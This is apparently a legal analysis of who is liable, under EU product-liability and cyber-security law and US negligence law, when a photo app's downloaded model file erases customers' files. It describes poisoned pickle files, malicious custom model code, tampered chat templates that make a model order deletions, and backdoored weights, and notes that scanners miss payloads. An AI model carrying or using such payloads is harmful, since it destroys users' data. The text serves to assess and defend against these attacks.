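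The firm has a stronger argument in the chat-template variant. The app carried out the model's command using a permission the customer had given, so in a sense it worked as designed. But Article 7 lists a product's design among the circumstances a court must consider, and under recital 32 a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designed a product with the ability to "develop unexpected behaviour". That recital is mainly about systems that keep learning after they are sold, which the photo app does not do, but the reasoning still fits an app that lets a model permanently delete files without confirmation.

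A security weakness can also be a defect in itself, for example when a product does not meet cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.

The firm's terms of use may have told customers that AI makes mistakes and that they should back up their files. Under Recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Labels and instructions do count among the circumstances in Article 7, so a prominent notice that the app was a test version, to be used only on copies of pictures, might lower the level of safety the public may expect. A sentence deep in the terms of use probably would not. Article 15 also forbids the firm from using its terms to exclude or cap its liability to an injured customer.

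Once one customer has proved the defect, other customers may find it easier to prove. According to recital 30, a court should be able to find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Lawmakers were probably thinking of objects such as medical implants, but every copy of one version of the app contains the same model file, which matching hashes can confirm. This would help a customer who lost the file along with the photographs.

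### Which losses count

The directive compensates only natural persons, so a company that used the app cannot claim under it. Individuals can claim for only some losses.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Erased family photographs | Yes | Nobody used the data for professional purposes |
| Erased client files | No | The customer used the data for professional purposes |
| Erased pictures that a customer used both at home and for work | No | Any professional use excludes data |
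| A damaged laptop that its owner used both at home and for work | Yes | The directive excludes only property used exclusively for work |
| Stolen passwords, with nothing erased | No | Recital 20 separates data leaks from destroyed data |
| Lost income, with no damage to property or data | No | Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss |

The rule for data is oddly stricter than the rule for laptops, in order to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits (Recital 22). Under these rules, a freelance photographer who keeps family pictures and commissioned work on one laptop could claim for the laptop and the family pictures but not for the commissioned work. If the photographer had also used a family picture to advertise the business, the firm could argue that it owed no compensation for that picture.

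Even a customer who wins may receive little. Recital 20 mentions the cost of recovering or restoring deleted files, and notes that there may be no material loss if a free backup exists. Permanently lost family photographs have no market price, and their value is mostly sentimental. Under Article 6, compensation for non-material loss depends on national law. In a country that doesn't compensate such loss, the customer might get back only what they paid a data-recovery company.

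The customer who lost client files has to use contract law or prove fault, both of which the directive leaves to national law.

### How customers could prove their case

A customer at home usually cannot show what a model file did, and the firm has most of the evidence. Article 9 therefore requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. In the photo-app case, this could include the commit from which the firm downloaded the model, the file's hash, the results of any scan and the records of its tests. According to recital 42, the firm may also have to compile new documents. Courts can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees the documents.

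Either party can seek evidence from the other. The firm could ask for a copy of the customer's disk to check whether other malware erased the files. The directive does not harmonise the rules on evidence held by third parties, so access to the hub's records would depend on national law.

Article 10 then lets courts presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them. A court must presume that the app was defective if the firm fails to disclose evidence it should have disclosed, if the app breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Recital 46's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An app that wipes a photo library while sorting it seems similar, but the customer would first have to show that the app deleted the photos.

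Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. Under Recital 47, courts judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and there may not be many for a new kind of attack.

A further presumption covers technically difficult cases. If a claimant would face excessive difficulties even after disclosure, they need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and adds that claimants need not explain an AI system's inner workings. The presumption may help customers most in the variants that are hardest to investigate, such as a backdoor in a model's weights, which nobody can read the way an expert can read the instructions in a pickle file. A court might see no excessive difficulty with a pickle file unless the payload had erased it.

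### The firm's defences

Under Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. A delayed trigger does not give the manufacturer this defence. The photographs disappeared weeks after the sale, but the app contained the payload from the beginning.

The answer is less obvious if the harmful content arrived later. The Mir2k account replaced its models' clean chat templates with poisoned ones days after publishing the models, and an app that always fetched the latest version would have picked up the change. The defence is still unavailable if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control. That includes third-party updates that the manufacturer authorises or consents to, and a firm that builds its app to fetch a stranger's updates has arguably consented to them. Under recital 18, a manufacturer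 does not consent merely by making it technically possible to add a component, so a firm whose customers choose and install their own models would have a much better defence.

The firm can also be liable for failing to supply a security update. If researchers found a bug in the app's loader after the sale and the firm never supplied a fix, it could not argue that the danger arose too late. If it supplied the fix and the customer negligently failed to install it, a court could reduce or refuse compensation. It is less clear whether a customer's failure to keep backups also counts as fault, because that failure made the loss permanent but did not erase the photographs.

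Article 11 also protects a manufacturer if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the particular firm knew. A small firm therefore cannot rely on its staff never having heard of malicious pickle files. The defence should fail for the pickle, custom-code and template variants, because a person with the right skills can read all three.

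This defence is strongest for a backdoor in the weights, because no known inspection can rule one out. But the firm would have to prove that nobody could have found this particular backdoor, and researchers have found some backdoors. The relevant period also includes the time when the firm could still update the app, so a detection method published after the sale may count against it. Customers can also argue that the defect was the app's freedom to delete files permanently, which anyone could have discovered by reading the app's own code. Member states can remove the defence for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it.

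### When the product was malicious from the start

Article 13 bars courts from reducing a manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party also contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a security vulnerability in a product. That attacker acts after the vulnerable product has left the manufacturer, whereas the stranger in the photo-app case acted before the firm had built anything.

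The firm would not reduce its liability by showing that Article 13 does not apply. The article covers damage with two causes, a defect and another person's act, and the firm might argue that here the stranger's act created the defect and so was not a second cause. But if the defect is the only cause, the firm is liable for all the damage.

A malicious component also makes the defect easier to prove than a vulnerability does. Nearly all software has security flaws, so a court judging a vulnerable product must decide how much security the public may expect. The court does not need to decide this when an app contains an instruction to erase its owner's files.

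Recital 49 protects a manufacturer that proves someone else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. A firm could use this protection if a thief stole an unfinished app and published it. The photo-app firm's situation is different because it released the app willingly, though it did not know about the payload.

Under strict liability, a firm that a criminal has deceived is in a weaker position than one whose product a criminal later attacked. Under fault-based liability, the deceived firm may be in the stronger position. If the payload was well hidden, that firm may have taken every reasonable precaution, whereas a firm that leaves a published vulnerability open for months has plainly been careless.

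### What care requires of someone who loads a stranger's model

The customer who lost client files would have to show what a reasonable firm would have done differently. National laws word this differently, but a court would generally consider how serious and well known the danger was, and how much effort it would have taken to avoid.

Ignoring a safe format is hard to defend when one is available. If a repository offers the same weights in both pickle and safetensors formats, choosing safetensors takes almost no extra effort, and Python's manual has warned against opening untrusted pickle files for more than twenty years. If the model comes only as a pickle file, a firm can use a restricted loader and look for another model if the loader rejects the file. Large, reputable companies still publish pickle files, so opening one is not careless in itself, but opening a stranger's without any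 restriction is careless, at least for a business that sells what it builds with the model.

The firm might reply that its competitors do the same. American courts have long treated common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care, but not proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most owners did not supply radios at the time.

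Scanner warnings are harder to assess because most of them are false. At the rates calculated from the MalHug study, about one flagged model in 79 is malicious. Suppose a malicious model would cost 10,000 customers €200 each, or €2 million in total. The expected loss from shipping a flagged model is:

€2,000,000 ÷ 79 ≈ €25,300

The expected loss from a model that nobody has scanned, with a risk of about one in 7,800, is about €256. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tugboat decision, proposed in 1947 that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. By that test, the firm should pay someone to read the file's instructions or choose a different model, even though the warning is probably wrong. Courts seldom calculate negligence this way, and the customer numbers are invented, but the result would change only if checking the file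 cost more than about €25,000.

A scanner's warning is stronger evidence that a firm was careless than a clean scan is that it was careful, because scanners are known to miss payloads. A firm that relied on a scanner alone could easily have done more.

The firm's carelessness must also have caused the damage. A customer who proves that the firm ignored basic advice could still lose if following that advice would not have stopped the payload.

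| Where the harmful content is | What would probably have stopped it | What would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Using safetensors or a restricted loader | Reading the custom model code |
| Custom model code | Reading the code, or leaving the trust option off | Using safetensors |
| Chat template | Comparing it with the original developer's template | Using a restricted loader for the weights |
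| Backdoored weights | Moving unwanted pictures to a recoverable folder | Scanning the file |

A recoverable folder would also have limited the damage from the template, but not from the pickle or custom-code payloads, which can erase files without using the app's functions.

### The EU's withdrawn proposal on proving fault

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the proposal's withdrawal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

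Members of the European Parliament debated the withdrawal of the proposal on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments, which had shown "big reluctance" to take the proposal forward. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability directive already cover some aspects of liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked for the proposal to be brought back. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Socialists and Greens were demanding more regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones.

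Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, where everyone accepts that the manufacturer should pay. Applied to the photo app, the comparison overlooks the new directive, which already treats the app much like the charger. Brando Benifei, an Italian member who helped negotiate the AI Act, identified a more specific gap in an interview that Soares cites. He argued that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims, and that the withdrawal leaves people with the difficulty of proving fault and causation. The customer who lost client files has this difficulty.

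The proposal would probably not have helped that customer much. A photo sorter is unlikely to be a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the disclosure rules would not have applied. The presumption concerned the output of an AI system, so it suits a case where a model passes on a command to delete files, but it is hard to apply to a pickle payload, which runs before the model has produced any output.

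Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It would cover the makers of an AI agent that plants malicious files, but not a person who plants them or the firm that person deceives.

### Foreseeable crime in American law

American courts have not settled whether a model file is a product, so a claimant there would probably also sue for negligence. The claimant has to show that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Foreseeability matters to both duty and causation, since courts generally do not hold people responsible for dangers nobody could have anticipated.

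Crimes by other people can be foreseeable. Bloomberg Law's *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets Revived on Appeal* (2025) reports on a Georgia medical practice whose data breach affected more than 79,000 patients and employees. Two of them sued, and in October 2025 the state's Court of Appeals let their case continue, holding that they had sufficiently alleged a duty of care based on the foreseeable risk of a breach. No Georgia appeals court had decided the point before, and courts in other states may disagree. The ruling also concerned an organisation's duty to people whose records it held, which is not quite the situation of an app on a customer's own computer.

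A defendant may still argue that the crime was an intervening cause, which broke the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the damage. Under section 449 of the second Restatement, this argument fails if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Someone who leaves a customer's door unlocked cannot use a burglary as a defense, because the risk of burglary is why the door should have been locked. Similarly, opening a stranger's pickle file without restrictions is dangerous because the stranger may have put harmful code in it.

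The order of events also counts against the firm. An intervening act normally comes after the defendant's careless one, but here the stranger planted the payload before the firm downloaded the file and decided to ship it. The firm would have a better argument if the attack used a method that nobody had described when the app went on sale. By late 2026, it could hardly say that about malicious pickle files, custom code or chat templates.

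The economic loss rule is a separate obstacle to negligence claims. It generally bars recovery of purely financial losses, especially those that a contract between the parties could have covered. The rule does not bar a claim for physical damage the app causes to a laptop. If the app only interrupts a business for a day, the owner will probably have to rely on the contract. Erased photographs are a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether losing data is property damage or a financial loss.

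### Delta v. CrowdStrike

A dispute over a faulty data file shows how an American court applies some of these rules to software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update for its Falcon program that crashed Windows computers around the world. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's annual report, calls it a "content configuration update". Gizmodo reports that the update passed the company's checks "despite containing problematic content data". As with many model files, the damage happened when an installed program read a data file.

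The update disabled more than eight million computers, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta Air Lines reset 40,000 servers by hand, cancelled 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's request to dismiss Delta's lawsuit. Delta's claims for gross negligence and computer trespass survived, and the judge's quoted words on fraud reject only claims about statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), which describes Delta as free to pursue much of its lawsuit, therefore seems closer to the ruling than Transportation Today, which describes most of the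 lawsuit as dismantled. Transportation Today is right, though, that the contract may leave Delta with far less money than it wants.

Gross negligence is a much more serious failure than ordinary carelessness. The judge accepted that Delta had alleged enough to support a claim of gross negligence, because Delta claimed that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on one computer. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge as also relying on the CrowdStrike president's public admission that the company had done something "horribly wrong".

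This reasoning would not easily apply to the photo-app firm, which tested its app and found nothing because nothing had yet triggered the payload. It would apply to a firm that never opened the model before selling it, and perhaps to one that ignored a scanner's warning. The Delta case also involved no criminal. CrowdStrike wrote the faulty file itself, so the court did not need to consider whether someone else's act broke the chain of causation.

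Delta bases its trespass claim on the allegation that CrowdStrike installed the update even though Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates. The photo-app customers installed the app willingly, so they could more easily make a similar claim against the stranger than against the firm.

Delta also claimed strict product liability at first. Transportation Today reports both that Delta withdrew this claim before the ruling and that the judge rejected it. If Delta had already withdrawn it, the judge had no reason to decide whether a faulty data file is a product, and the case is poor authority for either answer.

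The judge was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against applying the economic loss rule, reasoning that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid it. The rule has exceptions for duties that exist independently of a contract, such as the duty not to enter someone's computer without permission, which helps to explain how part of the case survived. The judge's reasoning seems less suited to a family that clicked "accept" on an app's standard terms. The customer with the client files is somewhere in between, because it is a business but had no real chance to negotiate.

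The ruling does not establish that CrowdStrike was negligent. At this stage, a Georgia court assumes the claimant's allegations are true and dismisses a claim only if certain that no version of the facts could support it. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

Airline passengers who sued CrowdStrike for negligence over delayed and cancelled flights fared worse. A federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025, ruling that a federal law, the Airline Deregulation Act, overrides such claims. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal without giving reasons in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026). Because the Texas court relied on that Act, the outcome offers little guidance on claims by people whose own computers a file has damaged.

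Delta's contract with CrowdStrike may matter more than fault. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects it to limit any award to "single-digit millions" of dollars, at most about 2% of the loss Delta claims. An American app maker could put a similar limit in its terms and argue that it binds a business customer. In the EU, Article 15 would make such a limit unenforceable against the customer who lost the family photographs, but not against the one who lost client files, because that claim falls outside the directive.

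## Which supplier answers for the harm

The photo app's customers have a contract only with the firm that sold it. The laboratory that trained the model, the stranger who altered it, and the maintainers of the libraries that open it also supplied parts of the app. Whether any of them has to pay depends on what they changed, whether they were acting commercially, and whether anyone can find them.

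### The malicious uploader

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly causing the transmission of a program or code. Damage includes making data unavailable, so erasing photographs counts. A federal appeals court read "transmission" broadly in *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), where an employee had wiped a company laptop with an erasure program. The court saw no relevant difference between a program that came from the internet and one that came from a disk. This reading counts against the stranger, who might argue that they transmitted nothing because they only left a file on a hub.

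The Act also lets victims sue, but usually only if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. Losses include the cost of restoring data but not its sentimental value. A family that spent $300 on data recovery would fall far short. Courts have disagreed about when victims can add their losses together to reach $5,000.

The Act does not allow civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. Customers can therefore sue the stranger under it, but not the firm for a careless design or a library's maintainers for an unsafe default. They can still sue for negligence under state law.

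EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states, except Denmark, to punish people who intentionally delete or alter computer data without the right to, at least in cases that are not minor. The maximum sentence must be at least two years in prison, or five if the attack causes serious damage. The directive also covers distributing a program designed mainly for such attacks, if the distributor intends someone to use it that way. The stranger may therefore have committed a crime by uploading the file, even before it deleted anyone's photographs. The need to prove intent protects researchers who upload harmless demonstrations, though someone who hides a working reverse shell in an ordinary-looking model would find it harder to deny criminal intent.

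Directive 2013/40 does not give victims a right to compensation, so they have to rely on national law. Someone who deliberately destroys another person's data is clearly at fault. In some countries, including France and Germany, victims can claim compensation as part of the criminal trial.

Strict liability probably doesn't apply to the stranger, who uploaded the file for free and wasn't running a business. That is probably true even if the stranger steals passwords to sell them. Recital 14 of the product liability directive treats software supplied in exchange for personal data as commercial, but this seems to mean an exchange the user agreed to, not theft.

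### The original author

The laboratory's own version of the model contained no payload. Under Article 8 of the European Union's product liability directive, the maker of a component is liable only if the component was defective, so the laboratory should not have to pay for harm caused by the stranger's altered copy.

The customers' best counterargument rests on the model's licence. Article 4(5) treats a change made by someone else as within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. If that change is a substantial modification, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose later. An open-source licence authorises everyone to modify the model, so a literal reading could make a commercial laboratory liable for every malicious copy.

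A court would probably reject that reading. Under it, nearly every change to an openly licensed model would be within the original author's control, which would leave little room for the separate rule that makes people who modify a product liable as its manufacturers. Requiring consent to the particular change makes more sense. A laboratory gives that consent when it accepts a stranger's converted file into its own repository, as Hugging Face's conversion tool invites owners to do.

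The laboratory is in a weaker position if the harmful content was in its own release. If an attacker poisoned its training data, the model would have been defective from the start. The laboratory could then be strictly liable, provided that the release was commercial and weights count as software. If an attacker hijacked its account and replaced the file, the laboratory could argue that it never supplied the malicious version. Customers might then claim that it was careless in protecting the account.

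People who write custom model code may have another defence. A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, states that computer code itself is not a product under the product liability directive, citing recital 13, which excludes only "the mere source code of software". Taken literally, the footnote would exclude nearly all software, even though the directive expressly covers software. The draft is also non-binding and concerns a different law. But code authors could cite it as an official text against the narrower reading of recital 13, under which code that a loader will run is a product. The firm would be liable for the finished app either way.

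### Repackagers and fine-tuners

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, is liable as its manufacturer under Article 8(2). Under Article 4(18), a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, the modification must both change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

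The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU's law on the security of digital products, has its own definition of a substantial change, which is one that either affects compliance with the act's security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. The number of altered bytes doesn't matter, because the test is about risk rather than size, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*.

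Nobody has yet applied either test to model files in a reported case. These are the likely results:

| Change to the model | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Converting pickle to safetensors without changing the numbers | No | The model does the same job with less risk |
| Compressing it to fit on a laptop | Usually not | The purpose is the same, and some loss of accuracy is expected |
| Compressing it in a way that activates hidden malicious behaviour | Probably | The model behaves differently and creates a new hazard |
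| Fine-tuning it on more pictures of the same kind | Usually not | The purpose and the risks stay the same |
| Fine-tuning a model that describes pictures so that it issues commands to delete them | Yes | Both the purpose and the hazard are new |
| Adding a payload | Yes | It makes the model unsafe |

The fifth row resembles an example in the European Commission's draft, in which a program that only displays data from machines gains the ability to control them. The third row is harder because the repackager may not know about the hidden behaviour. Strict liability applies regardless of what they knew, so an honest business could be liable for activating a fault that someone else planted.

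A fine-tuner has a defence under Article 11 if the defect is in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence works well if the payload is in a Python file that the fine-tuner never touched, but less well for a backdoor in the weights, because fine-tuning may have changed those weights. The fine-tuner would have to show that the backdoor came from the original model and that fine-tuning did not contribute to it, which might require testing both versions with the input that triggers it.

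Under two other rules, a repackager could be liable even if it makes only a minor change. First, recital 36 in the European Union's adopted text treats a business that puts its name or trademark on a product as the manufacturer, because it gives the impression of taking responsibility. A company that compresses a model and sells it under its own brand could therefore be liable. Second, a business that passes a product on without becoming its manufacturer may be a distributor. If no manufacturer or importer in the EU can be identified, an injured person can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and the distributor is liable if it fails to do so within a month. A commercial repackager should therefore record where it got each file, and from whom.

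A hobbyist who compresses models and gives them away is not supplying them commercially, so neither Article 8(2) nor the rule on distributors applies. The hobbyist could still be liable for carelessness under national law.

### The firm that built the app

The firm is the easiest supplier to hold liable. Article 8(1) makes a product's manufacturer responsible for damage from any defective component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate, even if the component is free and its author is exempt.

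If the firm is based outside the EU, customers can also claim against the business that imported the app, or against a representative in the EU whom the firm has authorised in writing to do certain tasks for it. Apps that customers download directly may have neither. The directive then allows claims against a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, but this option was designed for parcels and hardly fits a download.

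Article 12 makes suppliers who are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, so a customer can recover the full loss from any of them. Suppose a company sold the firm a defective model, and 400 customers each paid €150 to recover their files. The customers can claim the total loss of €60,000 from the firm without first working out the model maker's share of the blame.

The firm can then try to recover some or all of the €60,000 from the model's maker under Article 14. National law decides how the firm and the maker divide it. But Article 14 gives this right, called recourse, only against suppliers who are liable under the directive. A volunteer who published a free model isn't liable, and the stranger probably isn't either. The firm could still sue the stranger under national law for deliberately causing the damage, if it could find them. A firm that uses a free model usually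 takes on the whole risk, so it should budget for insurance and testing.

Under Article 12(2), the firm has no right of recourse against the maker of a defective software component if the firm waived that right by contract and the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting partner and linked companies, so a small subsidiary of a large technology company doesn't qualify.

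Customers can still claim from either company, but the waiver changes which one bears the final cost. If the photo-app firm had signed one in this example, it would bear the full €60,000 unless a customer chose to sue the model's maker. A waiver can protect a two-person start-up that might not survive claims from every firm that used its model, but the photo-app firm may be just as small and would gain nothing from it.

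### What "as is" clauses achieve

Many open models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the work "as is", with no promise that it is safe or fit for a particular purpose. The licence also excludes liability for damage, except where the law requires otherwise, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

Between businesses, such a clause can be effective. The photo-app firm would have little basis for suing a laboratory over a promise of quality that the licence expressly refused to make. A clause can also limit claims for ordinary negligence, depending on national law. It protects a malicious uploader much less. German law, for example, does not let people exclude liability in advance for harm they cause intentionally, so copying the Apache text into the repository would not protect the stranger.

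It is less clear whether an "as is" clause can block a firm's right of recourse against a large model developer. Article 15 protects only the injured person, which suggests businesses can divide the cost between themselves. But Article 12(2) expressly allows a waiver of recourse against small companies, and a court might infer that larger ones cannot have the same protection. A general disclaimer may also be too vague to count as an agreement to give up recourse. A developer who wants that protection should ask for a specific clause in a signed contract.

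Article 15 makes the clause unenforceable against a customer who has a claim under the directive, and recital 56 also rules out national laws that cap liability. The photo app's customers also never accepted the model's licence and had probably never heard of the laboratory.

Article 15 does not cover claims outside the directive. Someone who downloads a free model from a volunteer has to rely on national law, which may enforce the disclaimer.

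In the United States, under section 18 of the third Restatement, disclaimers do not defeat product liability claims for harm to people from new products. The section does not extend this protection to property damage, so a disclaimer in the app's terms may defeat a claim by a customer whose only loss is a wiped disk.

### Whether an unsafe default makes maintainers liable

PyTorch's standard load function opened pickle files without restrictions by default until January 2025, although a restricted loader had been available since 2022. If the photo-app firm used an older version with the default setting, its customers might ask why the maintainers had not made the restricted loader the default sooner.

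A strict-liability claim would first have to fall outside the open-source exclusion, which will usually exempt volunteers and non-profit foundations but not a company that sells a library. The customers would then have to show that the default made the library less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Under Article 7(3), the later change to the default would not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Their stronger evidence is that the restricted loader already existed and that PyTorch's own developers called the ordinary one "inherently unsafe". A warning in the documentation would not necessarily protect the seller from liability.

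The seller could argue that the app's design caused the defect, which is a defence for component makers under Article 11. This would be convincing if the firm had switched off a default restriction, but weaker if the firm had called the standard function as the library's own examples showed.

In a fault-based claim, a court would have to decide whether maintainers owe a duty of care to people who use apps the maintainers have never heard of. Maintainers also had a defensible reason to keep the old default, because the restricted loader rejects some harmless models and changing the default broke existing programs. But they know that many developers never change a default, and changing it themselves protects more people than thousands of separate warnings.

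A suit against volunteer maintainers seems weak if they clearly documented the unsafe default. The case is stronger against a company that sells a library and keeps such a default long after a workable alternative exists. It is stronger still when a safety setting fails, as when Transformers ran a stranger's code although the user had left `trust_remote_code` off. A developer who relied on that setting had followed the documentation.

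### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

National authorities enforce the CRA and can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. The CRA does not give customers a right to compensation, but a breach of its safety rules can help an injured customer's claim because it can lead a court to presume that the product is defective.

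The act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. That includes an app that someone downloads and installs on their phone, but not software that runs elsewhere and is only accessed remotely, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's final guidance of July 2026. The photo app would therefore be covered when it runs on customers' own computers.

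Article 13(5) requires a manufacturer to exercise due diligence when it builds others' components into its product, including free ones. In an example from the Commission's draft, a developer publishes a free library in a public package repository and collects donations. A manufacturer then builds the library into a product. Neither the developer nor the repository has any duties under the act, but the manufacturer has to check the library. A free model from a hub would fit the same pattern.

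The act's recitals suggest checking whether a component carries the CE mark (its maker's declaration that it complies), whether it gets regular security updates, and whether public databases list flaws in it. A stranger's week-old copy of a model would probably have no CE mark, no update history and no database entry. That leaves the recitals' other suggestion, extra security tests, so a firm that picks an obscure copy has more work to do than one that uses the original.

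Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another summary of the final guidance, explains that a firm that uses free components in its product is responsible for the product, but not for making each component comply with the act. If the firm finds a vulnerability in a component, it must also tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written.

**Open-source stewards.** The act places lighter duties on organisations that continuously support free software intended for commercial use but do not sell it. These stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. Under the Commission's draft, their reporting duties depend on what they do. A foundation that only manages a project's brand and events has no reporting duties. One that runs the project's servers must report severe incidents affecting them, and one that also supplies engineers must report vulnerabilities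 that attackers are exploiting. An individual cannot be a steward, so a hobbyist who maintains a free library has no duties under the act.

A company may be a steward for the free version of its software and a manufacturer for the paid one, but Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, points out that this rests on the Commission's non-binding guidance. The English text of the act defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to exclude any company that manufactures something else. The French text excludes only the manufacturer of the same product. Stewards cannot be fined, which makes the status attractive, but a laboratory that plans to rely on it takes some risk because both versions have equal legal force.

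Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to their national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This duty also covers products already on the market. Fermigier notes that malicious code running in a product or on a user's system can be a severe incident even if nobody has identified a flaw, which fits the photo-app case well.

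The firm must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that its app has been erasing pictures, and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning it. A final report is due one month after that notification. The firm must also inform affected users, which could give customers whose files are still intact time to remove the app. Small companies still have to report, but they face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

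The act's remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks, keep a bill of materials for its software and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless they expect the product to be used for less time. The European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* require products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The act also requires secure default settings, so a company that sells a library with an unrestricted pickle loader as its default would find that choice much harder to defend.

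These duties would not automatically apply to a photo app released in December 2026. The guidance treats every copy of a software version as placed on the market when the manufacturer first offers that version, so the app would keep its 2026 date until it is substantially modified. Replacing the poisoned model with a clean one should not count as a substantial modification, since security fixes generally reduce risk.

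Companies also have few technical standards to follow so far. The first European standard supporting the act has been published, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Following a standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the EU's Official Journal has cited that standard.

The March draft of the guidance has no chapter on AI models. Orrick's account of the July version mentions AI only in connection with the AI Act. The Commission may address that Act's overlap with the CRA in later guidance. Model suppliers therefore have to work from the general rules on software.

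Those rules fit some model files better than others. The CRA defines software as computer code, which the draft describes as instructions that a processor executes directly or that another program compiles or interprets. Custom model code clearly qualifies, and a pickle file probably does too, because the pickle machine interprets its instructions. A safetensors file holds no instructions, so its publisher could argue that it is not software and that Article 13(5) does not apply to it as a component. That argument would not help the photo-app firm much, because its app is software and from December 2027 its risk assessment will have to cover the whole app, including any commands the model can make it carry out.

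## When a model hub is liable for what it hosts

The hub in the photo-app case is easier to find than the stranger and probably richer than the firm. It stored the poisoned model and sent a copy to everyone who asked, but it did not write the payload, and nobody had complained about the file. The customers' chances of winning against the hub depend on what they accuse it of, because storing a stranger's file carries much less legal risk than vouching for it or running it.

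### Host, distributor or publisher

A host stores files at its users' request. A publisher decides what to issue and is liable for it much as the author is. A distributor passes on other people's work, and in traditional American libel law it is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the work contained. For example, a newspaper is the publisher of the letters it prints, while a newsagent is only a distributor. In EU product law, "distributor" instead means a business that supplies a product it neither made nor imported.

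Hugging Face's activities fit several of these roles:

| Activity | Closest role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a stranger's repository | Host | The uploader chose the files |
| Showing search results | Host | The user asked for them |
| Promoting a model on a trending list | Host in the EU, disputed in the US | The hub's software chose what to show |
| Showing a scan badge | Publisher of the badge | It is the hub's own statement |
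| Converting a file to safetensors | Probably host | The process is automatic and the user requested it |
| Running a model on its own computers | Supplier of a service or of software | The hub does much more than store the file |

A firm that relied on a scan badge could base its claim on the badge instead of the file. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, says people can see "safety results" before they download a model, which makes a clean scan sound like an assurance. But a badge reporting that a scanner found nothing is usually accurate, even if the file is malicious. The firm would have a better claim if the scan had failed and the hub had labelled the file clean anyway.

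Converting models becomes riskier for the hub if an attacker takes over the conversion service, which HiddenLayer found was possible. Customers could then blame the hub's poor security for the altered weights.

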